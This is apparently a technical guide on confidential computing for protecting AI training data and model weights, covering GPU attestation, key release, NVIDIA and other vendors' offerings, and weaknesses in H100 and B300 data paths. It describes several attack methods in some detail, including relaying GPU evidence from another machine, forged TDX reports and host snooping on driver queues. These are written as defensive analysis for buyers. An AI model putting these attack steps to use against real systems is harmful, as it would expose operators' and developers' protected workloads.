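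NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. The domain spans many separate computers, each with its own operating system, rather than one virtual machine, so a customer whose job uses all 72 GPUs has to verify several machines. Buyers should ask how many GPUs each machine controls.

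### Accelerators from other companies

Vendors and cloud providers use the word "confidential" for two kinds of assurance. The first is hardware attestation, in which the accelerator signs a report of its identity, its firmware and whether its trusted mode is on. The customer can check this report before sending any data. The second is a promise from the operator, for example that its staff can't log in to the machines. An outside auditor may support such a promise, but the customer can't check it on the day of the training run, and it offers little protection if the customer distrusts the operator.

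This distinction matters for companies that train on several kinds of chip. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs, and that OpenAI signed deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025. The same weights may therefore run on chips with very different security designs, and a thief could steal them by attacking only the least secure chip.

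According to the essay, Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, so a customer who trains on them relies on Google's own controls. Encrypted storage or an enclave on the processor next to the TPU doesn't change this, because a TPU, like a GPU, computes on plaintext.

Amazon bases its security claims for Trainium on Nitro, the hardware and software that separate customers' machines from Amazon's staff. Amazon designed Nitro to give operators no way to log in to a customer's machine. In 2024 it announced plans for an encrypted path to its Trainium2 chips. A customer should ask whether that path is now available and whether the Trainium chip signs its own attestation report. If only the host machine signs one, the customer still relies on Amazon's word about the accelerator and its links.

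AMD and Intel accelerators need particular care because the companies' well-documented processor enclaves do not cover them. SEV-SNP on an AMD processor protects the virtual machine's memory but not an AMD Instinct accelerator in the same server. Likewise, TDX on an Intel processor does not cover an Intel Gaudi accelerator. Huawei researchers published a confidential-computing design for the company's Ascend chips in 2024, but it is a research design rather than a product that customers can verify.

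A buyer should treat protection on any accelerator from these three companies as unproven until the vendor publishes a document that names the exact product, describes its attestation report and lists the links it encrypts. An accelerator without that document may still suit work where the customer trusts the operator.

### What customers can rent

NVIDIA now supports three ways to set up a confidential machine, which differ in whom the customer has to trust. One is a confidential virtual machine, which keeps out the cloud provider's host software. Another is confidential containers, which do the same for programs managed with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each group of containers gets its own protected virtual machine.

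NVIDIA launched the third form, Confidential Bare Metal, in October 2026 for AI companies that rent whole servers. The customer installs and runs all the software, including the host's operating system, so the provider has no hypervisor on the machine. NVIDIA notes that the customer's own host software and administrators remain trusted. This form suits a developer who mainly worries about the provider, but is less suitable for one who also worries about its own staff, because the job is no longer protected from whoever administers the host. In all three forms, the provider still has physical access to the servers.

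Confidential machines with one GPU have been on sale the longest. Microsoft released a virtual machine with one H100 and an AMD processor in 2024, and Google added one with an H100 and Intel TDX. Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* lists a single RTX PRO 6000 at $2.78 an hour.

Verda also rents confidential servers with eight GPUs, and its prices show roughly what such a machine costs:

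| Server | Price per GPU-hour | Price per hour for all eight | Spot price per hour for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | $9.32 | $74.56 | $37.28 |
| 8 × B300 | $11.92 | $95.36 | $47.68 |

A 30-day run on eight B200s would cost about $54,000 at the normal rate. Spot machines cost half as much, but providers can generally take them back at short notice. After each interruption, the developer would have to verify a new machine and reload a checkpoint.

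For larger systems, Sina reports that Google is extending its support to A4X Max machines, which use NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks. Sina also names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Sina's report doesn't give the number of GPUs in each A4X Max machine or the sizes the other providers offer. A customer should get the size and the confidential mode confirmed in writing, since a provider may support the technology on only some of its servers.

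For companies that prefer to own their hardware, Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo plan to offer the feature in NVIDIA-certified servers. NVIDIA validates whole configurations rather than GPUs alone. One example is a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Other servers need their own validation. Production use may also require a licence from NVIDIA.

### Questions for a buyer

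Whether renting or buying, a developer can start with the same questions:

- Does the vendor list this exact combination of accelerator, firmware, driver, processor and mode as supported?
- Can the customer get a signed report from every accelerator and check it before sending any keys?
- Which links carry readable data in this mode, and who can physically reach them?
- Who installs and administers the software outside the enclave?
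- Does the training program run unchanged when the mode is on?

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing with no code changes, but on its product page it also limits this claim to "many supported workloads". The August 2025 release notes list dozens of programming functions that do not work in confidential mode, including the one that lets a program mark existing main memory for fast transfers to the GPU. Standard training software may avoid these functions, but a company's own data-loading code may not, so the code is worth testing in confidential mode.

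**Fine-tuning on one GPU.** Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, often on private data. A single GPU has no traffic with other GPUs to protect, and a Hopper GPU in confidential mode already encrypts its traffic with the CPU, so the buyer can choose mainly by memory and price. At 16 bytes per weight, an H100 with 80 GB could fully train at most 5 billion weights, and fewer in practice because activations also need memory. Many developers instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. A frozen model with 30 billion weights takes 60 GB at two bytes each, which leaves 20 GB for everything else.

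The RTX PRO 6000 is cheaper, but the release notes mention only that it encrypts the data in its memory. A buyer worried about physical attacks should ask whether it also detects changes to that data.

The buyer should also ask how the provider divides its servers. Since August 2025, NVIDIA's software has allowed several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. But NVIDIA's container system requires all the GPUs on a server to go to one virtual machine, so a customer who wants containers may have to pay for eight GPUs to use one. Customers cannot rent a fraction of a GPU, because NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* rules out both of the company's methods for sharing one GPU among several users.

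**Training across eight GPUs.** Memory may rule out the H100, because the 41-billion-weight model needs 656 GB before activations and eight H100s have 640 GB. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have enough room. The GPU generations differ more in how they protect the links between GPUs. On Hopper, fully sharded training of this model would send about 215 GB of unencrypted weights and gradients from each GPU in every step. A developer who does not trust the people with physical access to the server should therefore choose Blackwell or Rubin and ask the provider to confirm that NVLink encryption is on. The signed reports need to cover all eight GPUs and, on Hopper, the four switch chips.

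Hopper's eight-GPU mode has other limits that matter for a long run. It supports only NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and NVIDIA's profiling tools do not work in it. It also can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. If a run uses up the unique numbers that AES-GCM needs to encrypt new messages, transfers fail and the program crashes. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine, so developers should schedule restarts to coincide with checkpoints. The August 2025 notes list the same lack of key replacement for single Blackwell GPUs, and a buyer should ask whether the current driver has fixed it.

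Finally, the developer should consider whether the run might need more than one server. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's method for moving data directly between a GPU and a network card. Large clusters depend on this method for speed, so a set-up that works well with eight GPUs may slow down sharply with sixteen.

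## Verifying the CPU, GPUs and switches before releasing data

A server may support protections that are not turned on, so the developer needs to confirm that they are on when the run starts. Until then, the training data and starting weights should stay encrypted, and a key service outside the provider's control should hold the keys. The service releases the keys after checking signed evidence from the processor, the GPUs and, in some systems, the switches between the GPUs.

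Software inside the virtual machine can't do this alone, because the host creates the machine and could start an altered image that always reports success. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, therefore treats a new TDX virtual machine as untrusted until a signed report shows what it contains. That machine must in turn get proof from its GPU before using it.

### Measured start of the virtual machine

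When a TDX virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint, also called a measurement) of its initial contents, mainly its virtual firmware. It also records a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines. As the machine boots, each stage adds the hash of the next to one of four runtime registers. Software can't overwrite these registers. It can only extend them:

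new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The result depends on every component and the order in which they started, so malicious software that starts late can't restore the value a clean boot would produce.

The developer has to know the right values in advance. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tried to predict them for an Ubuntu image on Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. Its prediction for one of the runtime registers matched exactly. Google's tool reproduced the measurement of the virtual firmware, but part of that firmware's source code was not open to inspection. CENSUS did not predict the first runtime register, which varies more between boots. A developer in the same position could recognise its own operating system but would have to trust some of Google's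 firmware without inspecting it.

The virtual machine can't sign its own report, so it asks the processor for a local one and passes this to an Intel enclave outside the virtual machine, which signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own choosing, usually including a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks for this one check so that an old report won't pass. AMD's reports also have room for such data. Asad and colleagues describe an optional AMD feature, the Identity Block, that lets the owner commit to the expected measurement before launch.

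### Secure boot and the SPDM session on an H100

Gu and colleagues traced the start-up of an H100 by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and comparing the results with the company's patents. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors, but they could assign only one GPU to the confidential virtual machine because their platform did not support the multi-GPU mode.

An H100 contains several small security processors that start in a fixed order. The Foundation Security Processor comes first. Its permanent boot code checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller checks it too. Next is the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. Its firmware arrives with the driver, so it passes through memory that the host can alter:

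1. The driver places two firmware images in unprotected memory.
2. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address of the first image, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the image and verifies NVIDIA's signature.
4. The first image starts, copies the second into GPU memory and verifies it.
5. The GPU System Processor starts running the second image.

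In steps 3 and 4, the GPU copies each image before checking it. If it checked the image in shared memory and copied it afterwards, the host could replace the image between the check and the copy.

The Secure Processor starts last. According to the patents, it sets up the protected GPU memory, which the host can't access, and produces the attestation report. Red Hat (2026) notes that the GPU verifies its firmware before the operating system can communicate with it.

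The driver inside the virtual machine then opens a session with the GPU System Processor using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the standard protocol for proving a device's identity and agreeing on secret keys. The two sides agree on a master secret and use it to derive the keys for later transfers.

The setting that turns on confidential mode is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect only at the next reset. During a reset, the Secure Processor can wipe the GPU's memory before the host can see it. If an administrator switches the mode off, the training run should therefore end without exposing its data.

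When confidential mode is off, host administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers over PCIe. Confidential mode puts a firewall in front of these registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the H100's whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, as an attacker might, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
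|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78 percent figure overstates how much the firewall blocks, because most of the space returned errors even with the mode off. The drop in fields with non-zero values, from about 333,000 to 1,042, is a better measure. NVIDIA does not document what the remaining fields do, and Gu and colleagues have asked the company to explain why they must stay visible. The scan covered only reads, so it does not show which registers the host can still write to.

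### Certificates, signed report and reference values

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and only the Secure Processor can access it. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

The verifier then collects five certificates that together link the key that signs the report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies one for its attestation key and one for its device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which cover NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root key. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching chain.

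Next, the verifier requests the report. The GPU includes the verifier's nonce in the data it signs (*EnclaveX*, 2026). An H100 report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions (the VBIOS is the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses these versions to download files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures, and compares each record with its reference value. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

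This comparison catches problems that a signature check can't. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from its verification service, Trust Authority, covering two Blackwell GPUs. The second GPU has valid certificates, a correct signature and a matching nonce, but it fails because its driver and VBIOS do not match the reference versions. The overall result is therefore negative, although the first GPU passes.

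Attestation can also raise false alarms. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation fails with a mismatch at record 9, and says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Waiting for corrected reference values is safer than ignoring that record, because a real change to the same component would look identical.

While checking the certificate chain, the verifier also asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because someone stole a key. The request can include its own nonce, so that nobody can replay an answer from before the revocation. Sample results from Intel's service show the same status checks for the reference files' certificates. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists an option to accept certificates that are on hold (temporarily suspended), which should be off in production runs.

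Once every check has passed, software in the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready. CENSUS found that the virtual machine had to do this after every reboot before workloads would run. The ready state did not appear in the attestation report, so a key service can't confirm it from the GPU's evidence. The service also should not treat the ready state as proof that the checks took place, because software inside the virtual machine sets it.

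Accounts differ on how much the GPU itself enforces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. In the H100 sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the driver and GPU agree on keys during start-up, and the user decides afterwards whether to mark the GPU ready. A cautious design would assume the second account and have the key service withhold decryption keys until attestation succeeds.

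### What stayed closed to inspection

Gu and colleagues could observe the driver's side of the start-up but not the GPU's, because the security processors' firmware is closed and the handover from the GPU System Processor to the Secure Processor happens inside the chip. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the Foundation Security Processor sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but NVIDIA's patents assign this role to the Secure Processor. The researchers consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They also found signs in the driver that on Blackwell the Secure Processor can start the GPU System Processor, so the H100 sequence may not hold for newer chips.

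Reference values don't solve this problem, because a match identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it is safe. CENSUS raised the same concern about the whole system, pointing to firmware that outsiders cannot verify and to signing arrangements that concentrate trust in the vendors. A customer who completes every check has good evidence that the machine is in the state NVIDIA and the processor maker intended, but must still rely partly on trust in those companies that this state is secure.

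### Releasing the keys

The key service still has to deliver the keys to the attested environment. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that attestation describes an environment, and that the connection must separately tie this description to the endpoint receiving the data. Otherwise, an attacker could show the service a genuine report and collect the keys on a different machine.

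One solution uses the 64 bytes that a TDX virtual machine can add to its report:

1. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It puts a hash of the public key and the service's nonce into the CPU report.
3. It sends the CPU report, the GPU reports and the public key to the key service.
4. The service checks the reports and confirms that the public key matches the hash.
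5. It encrypts the data keys with that public key, so only this virtual machine can open them.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for the results of such checks. The proposal, by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, covers TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure and includes a field for a temporary key of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than an agreed standard.

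Their sample result shows why a key service needs its own rules. It gives the CPU part a favourable overall status but lists the processor's security version as out of date and names two Intel security advisories. A developer with valuable weights may want to refuse such a machine. The key service should also reject any virtual machine in debug mode, even if all its measurements are correct, because the host can read its private memory. CENSUS likewise advises customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely only on a verification service's verdict.

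Verification results also expire. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes and the one in the draft by Kostal and colleagues for eight hours, so neither would cover a run that lasts for weeks. The draft assumes that the hardware stays fixed after the check and requires the platform to block changes such as plugging in another GPU. Developers can repeat the whole check whenever they restart the virtual machine or load a checkpoint.

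### Valid reports from two different machines

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Suppose an attacker has machine A, with a genuine TDX processor and an unprotected GPU, and machine B, with an H100 in confidential mode. The attack would work as follows:

1. The key service sends a nonce to machine A.
2. Machine A's processor signs a report containing the nonce.
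3. The attacker forwards the same nonce to machine B, whose GPU also signs a report containing it.
4. The attacker sends both reports to the key service.
5. Both pass, and the service sends the keys to machine A, where the unprotected GPU handles readable data.

Using one nonce for both reports doesn't help. It shows that both are new, but anyone can forward a nonce.

The attack should fail if machine A runs an image that the developer built carefully. The driver in that image opens an SPDM session with the GPU it will use, and the image can stop unless the same GPU signed the report. The attacker could forward the whole session to machine B, but then machine B's protected GPU would run the computation and the traffic would stay encrypted in transit. The attack could succeed if the image accepts GPU evidence from elsewhere, or if the attacker controls the software on machine A.

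Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second case in *TEE.fail*. They used a physical attack on the memory bus to obtain a key that let them forge TDX reports. They could then pass off GPU evidence from a different computer as their own, and they ran unprotected workloads while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The attack did not break the GPU's cryptography, but in the deployment they tested, requiring a GPU report added no real obstacle once the CPU report could be forged.

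Several kinds of binding can stop relayed evidence:

- **GPU identity in the CPU report.** The measured software puts a hash of the GPU's certificate into the CPU report, along with the nonce and public key. The verifier then knows which GPU this virtual machine checked. This works as long as the attacker can't forge CPU reports.
- **A key specific to the machine.** In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two enclaves on one computer derive the same secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, which fails if someone has relayed the request to another computer. The method links CPU enclaves, so a GPU would still need its own link to one of them.
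- **Evidence from the server.** Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, tie the virtual machine's report to the server's TPM, a security component that records and signs how a computer started. This shows that the virtual machine is running on hardware from a known cloud provider, which would make an attack like that of Chuang and colleagues harder to carry out from a private workshop. The customer has to trust the provider's evidence as well as the processor maker's.
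- **A check by the processor's own trusted software.** Newer PCIe standards let this software verify a device's identity before the device can reach the virtual machine's private memory.

Current verification services vary in how strongly they bind the CPU and GPU together. Intel's Trust Authority collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately, checks the CPU part itself, and forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's service. It then puts both results in one signed token. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU's server can be local or remote, and the sample token has no field to show that the CPU and GPU belong together. The customer has to get that assurance from the measured software in the virtual machine.

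*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for each machine, and one service checks that evidence alongside the CPU measurement. The design treats the CPU as the trust anchor, so the link between the GPU and CPU also depends on the CPU evidence being genuine.

Kostal and colleagues address the problem most directly. Their format has a field that records whether all the parts are provably bound to one another, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The customer should release secrets only when the verifier has found that every part is bound and trusted. But the field is optional, and the draft does not specify how a verifier should determine its value. A key service should treat a missing or "unknown" value as a failure unless it has another way to check the binding.

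The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out most large training runs. The July 2026 revision by Kostal and colleagues keeps this assumption. A favourable result in this format can therefore support a job in which each GPU works alone, but it doesn't cover the exchange of gradients.

### Eight GPUs and four switches

In Protected PCIe mode on Hopper servers, one customer receives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips, and NVIDIA's attestation measures both. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the check should confirm that every GPU is in this mode, the switches are configured properly, all twelve devices have valid measurements, and the connections between them match the expected layout.

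NVIDIA's verifier checks the GPUs first and collects evidence from the switches only if the GPUs pass. If the switches also pass, it checks the topology, meaning which devices connect to which, because twelve valid reports don't show this. NVIDIA's tool then sets the GPUs' ready state and lists the result for each device.

The tool runs inside the virtual machine, so its printed result is only as trustworthy as the image it runs in. The developer can include the tool in the measured image and have the image stop if a check fails, or send the original reports to the key service for a second check. Customers can make the comparison locally or through NVIDIA's online service. Local checking still depends on NVIDIA. Intel notes that its own local option needs NVIDIA's reference files and certificate status.

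An attacker could also leave out a GPU when many are checked together. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall result with details for each. Its sample rules check each GPU in the result but not how many there are, so an attacker could submit seven good reports, omit the eighth GPU, and still pass. The developer should add a rule requiring exactly eight entries, each with a different device identifier, which also prevents one good GPU from appearing twice.

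Even if all twelve devices pass, someone with physical access could still read the NVLink traffic, which this mode leaves unencrypted.

### Unverified routing on B300 servers

Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink traffic, but it also lets several customers share a server's switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs and two switch chips. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and programs the switches before each virtual machine starts.

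In their tests of the separation, two customers with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each could see only its own GPUs. Two virtual machines with four GPUs each also started side by side, and GPU attestation passed in both.

From inside the virtual machine, the customer can verify the TDX report, the GPUs' reports, confidential mode and ready state, and the health and layout of the NVLink connections. Yin and Wang found that the customer can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration, or the routing tables that decide where the switches send NVLink traffic. The untrusted host controls all three.

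Encryption makes this gap much less serious. The table shows what a malicious host could do by changing the routing, assuming each sending GPU encrypts its data, only the intended GPU can decrypt it, and the receiver checks every message for changes and replays.

| Action | Without NVLink encryption | With NVLink encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect traffic to a GPU the attacker controls | Reveals weights, gradients or activations | Gives the attacker ciphertext |
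| Send altered data to a customer's GPU | Can change the training | The receiving GPU rejects it |
| Deliver data to the wrong GPU in the same group | That GPU may use it | That GPU can't decrypt it |
| Record the size and timing of transfers | Possible | Still possible |
| Drop or delay traffic | Stalls the run | Still stalls the run |

The unverified routing therefore mainly threatens the availability of the run and the privacy of its traffic pattern. The content stays safe only if the assumptions hold, most importantly that the host's fabric software can't choose or learn the NVLink keys. If it could, encryption would give no protection against it. Buyers should ask NVIDIA which component creates these keys and whether a GPU verifies another GPU before sharing one. Yin and Wang's evidence that encryption was on is the mode reported by the driver inside the virtual machine. This evidence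 is useful because the driver is part of the measured software, but it isn't an independent test of the traffic.

Switches that add up gradients themselves would have to work on unencrypted numbers, so the developer would have to verify these switches as carefully as the GPUs.

Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest, signing the routing tables, and eventually using device attestation based on the newer PCIe standards. NVIDIA's rack systems already have part of what this requires. Each switch tray contains a small computer with a TPM, and according to NVIDIA's documentation, attestation covers its core firmware, drivers and security configuration. This can expose a tray that started with altered firmware, but the listed measurements do not include the routing tables.

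### Failures and how they show

Some failures stop the verifier before it has checked anything. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* describes errors caused by missing tools or mismatched drivers rather than an attack. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire before the check finishes. The key service should withhold the keys in all these cases, and the operator should repeat the check with a new nonce. A rule that skips verification during an outage would let the host bypass the check easily, because the host can block the network connection at any time.

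The most serious failures in the table are those that produce no error.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The host starts an altered virtual machine | The initial measurement or a runtime register differs from the expected value | Withhold the keys |
| The virtual machine is in debug mode | The debug field is true, though the measurements may be correct | Withhold the keys |
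| The processor has known security flaws | The status is "OutOfDate" and lists advisories, though the overall result may be favourable | Apply the developer's own rule |
| Someone replays an old report | The nonce does not match | Withhold the keys and start again |
| A GPU has unexpected firmware or driver versions | The result is "comparison-fail", even with a valid signature | Remove the GPU or correct its software |
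| NVIDIA has revoked or suspended a certificate | The status is revoked or on hold | Reject the device |
| The GPU driver or Fabric Manager is faulty | NVIDIA's management library times out or fails to start | Reinstall both |
| The switch driver does not match the GPU driver | The switch library gives an initialisation warning | Install the matching version |
| The virtual machine has rebooted | Workloads do not start because the GPU is not ready | Repeat the full check, then mark it ready |
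| A report is missing or appears twice | The overall result may still be positive | Count the entries and compare device identifiers |
| The GPU report comes from another machine | Often no error; the binding field may be "false", "unknown" or absent | Require the CPU report to identify the GPU |
| The host changes the hardware after the check | No error until the next check | Block such changes and check again at restarts |
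| Someone taps NVLink on a Hopper server | No error | Use hardware with NVLink encryption |
| The host changes the routing on a B300 server | Possibly a stall or a fault in the connections, but nothing in the signed evidence | Confirm that NVLink encryption is on and who controls its keys |

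## Protecting transfers between the enclave and each GPU

Once the key service releases the keys, software in the confidential virtual machine can decrypt the training data and starting weights into the machine's private memory. On current systems, the GPU driver then encrypts both again and passes them through a staging buffer into protected GPU memory.

### One batch through the staging buffer

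In the earlier example of a 41-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, each GPU receives 2 MB of training text per step. The transfer goes through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs:

1. The training program asks CUDA to copy the batch to the GPU.
2. CUDA's driver, inside the virtual machine, encrypts a piece of the batch with AES-GCM and computes its tag.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer.
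4. It sends a command to a copy engine, one of the GPU's units for moving data.
5. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag, and decrypts the data into protected GPU memory.
6. The GPU writes an encrypted completion signal to shared memory, where the driver can read it.

Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this sequence because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA driver. A measurement on a B200 supports their account. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, researchers at Confidential.ai put a probe on the decryption function of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses. They then copied 8.9 GB from the GPU to the enclave. The probe recorded 17,505 calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the staging buffers. If transfers to the GPU use the same size, the 2 MB batch crosses in about four pieces.

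Results take the reverse route. They include small numbers, such as the model's prediction error, and occasionally a whole checkpoint. The copy engine encrypts each result with a different key from the one used for inputs and writes it to the staging buffer. The driver then verifies and decrypts it in private memory. For messages from the GPU System Processor, the unit that manages the chip, Gu and colleagues saw the driver copy the ciphertext into private memory before checking it, just as the GPU copies its firmware before checking the signature.

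The GPU also guards against mistakes in the training program. Its copy engines encrypt anything that moves from protected to unprotected memory. Once an arithmetic unit has used protected memory, the GPU blocks it from all other memory. If the program then mistakenly tries to write weights where the host can read them, the write causes a fault.

### Separate keys for each kind of traffic

The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret in their SPDM session, before attestation. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it:

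| GPU engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Management requests and replies | 2 |
| GPU System Processor | Small memory transfers | 2 |
| GPU System Processor | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| Secure Processor | Data and commands sent to it | 4 |
| Secure Processor | Commands to wipe memory | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk transfers | 32 |

Each copy engine has four keys, one for each combination of direction and privilege level (operating system drivers or ordinary programs). If the host takes a message that came from the GPU and sends it back as if it came from the enclave, the tag won't match, because each direction uses a different key. A program that leaks its own keys doesn't expose the drivers' traffic, which is protected by separate keys.

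Each channel, a queue of commands for one engine, also keeps a separate counter for each direction. These counters prevent replay because an old batch that the host puts back in the staging buffer fails its tag check. Channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep their own counters, so the design is secure only if two channels never use the same number with the same key.

The Secure Processor can decrypt and verify messages but can't encrypt them. It has no keys for sending anything back to the enclave, and this causes two of the weaknesses described below.

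### Why commands and program code need protection

Encrypting the batch and the weights would achieve little if the host could still decide what the GPU does with them. Gu and colleagues list five kinds of CUDA data that need protection:

- the training data and weights;
- the compiled GPU programs (kernels);
- the arguments for each program, such as sizes and memory addresses;
- the launch settings, which tell the GPU where the program is and how to divide the work;
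- the command queues.

If an attacker changed one address in the arguments, the optimizer could update the wrong layer. A substituted program could do more harm by corrupting the weights or leaking them slowly through the timing of transfers. It couldn't send out readable weights directly, because the copy engines would still encrypt whatever left protected memory.

Without confidential mode, the CPU writes arguments and launch settings to the GPU in plaintext. Gu and colleagues expect that in confidential mode the driver encrypts them and one of the GPU's security engines fetches and checks them just before launch.

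### Six data paths on the H100

Gu and colleagues used their monitoring code to examine each path between the enclave and an H100. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could. Their two test machines ran driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15.

| Path | What the host can see or change | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Management requests | Can read queue headers and change queue pointers | Encrypt headers and pointers as well as contents |
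| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Can estimate the transfer size from its timing | Make every request take the same time, or add random delays |
| Memory fault reports | Can see when the GPU logs a new fault | None proposed; low risk |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically | Can read and change the queue, its pointer and the completion signals of one set-up channel | Encrypt these fields |
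| Memory wiping | Can read commands, and can read and change completion signals | Protect the channel more strongly |
| CUDA | Unknown | Protect all five kinds of data listed above |

The driver encrypts the contents of each management request to the GPU System Processor but leaves the request's headers readable. To interpret the traffic, Gu and colleagues extracted the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. They found that the headers include a sequence number and a count of the queue slots the request occupies. When a request takes more than one slot, an observer can identify its type from this count with high accuracy.

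An attacker first has to find the queue in the machine's memory. NVIDIA's design makes this easy because a table of 129 addresses lists every part of the queues and starts with the table's own address. The attacker can check each 4,096-byte page until finding one that starts with its own address. For a virtual machine with 64 GB of memory, such as the ones in these tests, that means about 16 million reads.

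The pointers to the next request to read or write are also in plaintext, and the host can change them. Gu and colleagues warn that changing them could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder requests, but they do not describe a successful attack. The effect depends on how the GPU System Processor uses its counters. If it takes each number from its own counter, as the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered request should fail its tag check and the run would probably stall.

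**Transfers through the GPU System Processor.** The driver uses this path for its own small transfers. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 of them (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the request itself accounts for most of the delay. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An attacker who times the requests can therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but this reveals little about a training run that moves gigabytes by other paths.

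**Memory faults.** When a program uses an invalid address, the GPU records a fault in protected memory. The GPU System Processor encrypts the record and copies it to a buffer in shared memory for the driver. The host can still see a pointer that advances with each new fault. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

With unified memory, the command queues should be in protected GPU memory, but the driver can't write there directly. At start-up, the driver therefore sends the Secure Processor a set of fixed commands, signed with a shared key, that set up 16 pairs of channels inside protected memory. From then on, the driver encrypts each task, and a command already in protected memory fetches, decrypts and starts it.

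The first channel is the weak point because its queue, pointer and completion signals remain in plaintext in shared memory. The host could point the queue at its own commands, but the Secure Processor should reject them because they lack a valid signature. The 16 later pairs don't have this problem, since their queues are in protected memory and their completion signals are encrypted.

**Memory wiping.** The driver sends the Secure Processor commands to clear GPU memory that a program no longer needs. It signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can observe the wiping but can't alter the commands. The completion signals are unprotected because the Secure Processor can't encrypt. A forged signal could lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data. The host still couldn't access that memory, and a reset would wipe it.

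NVIDIA's earlier drivers signed wipe commands with a key that other commands also used. Newer drivers have two keys just for wiping, including an encryption key that the driver doesn't yet use. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may plan to use it to encrypt wipe commands later.

The CUDA path carries the training data, the weights and the programs, but it is the only path whose protection Gu and colleagues could not judge. They replaced OpenSSL with a modified version and saw CUDA's driver use the expected keys for the copy engines and the Secure Processor. They could not see how the driver protects launches and command queues.

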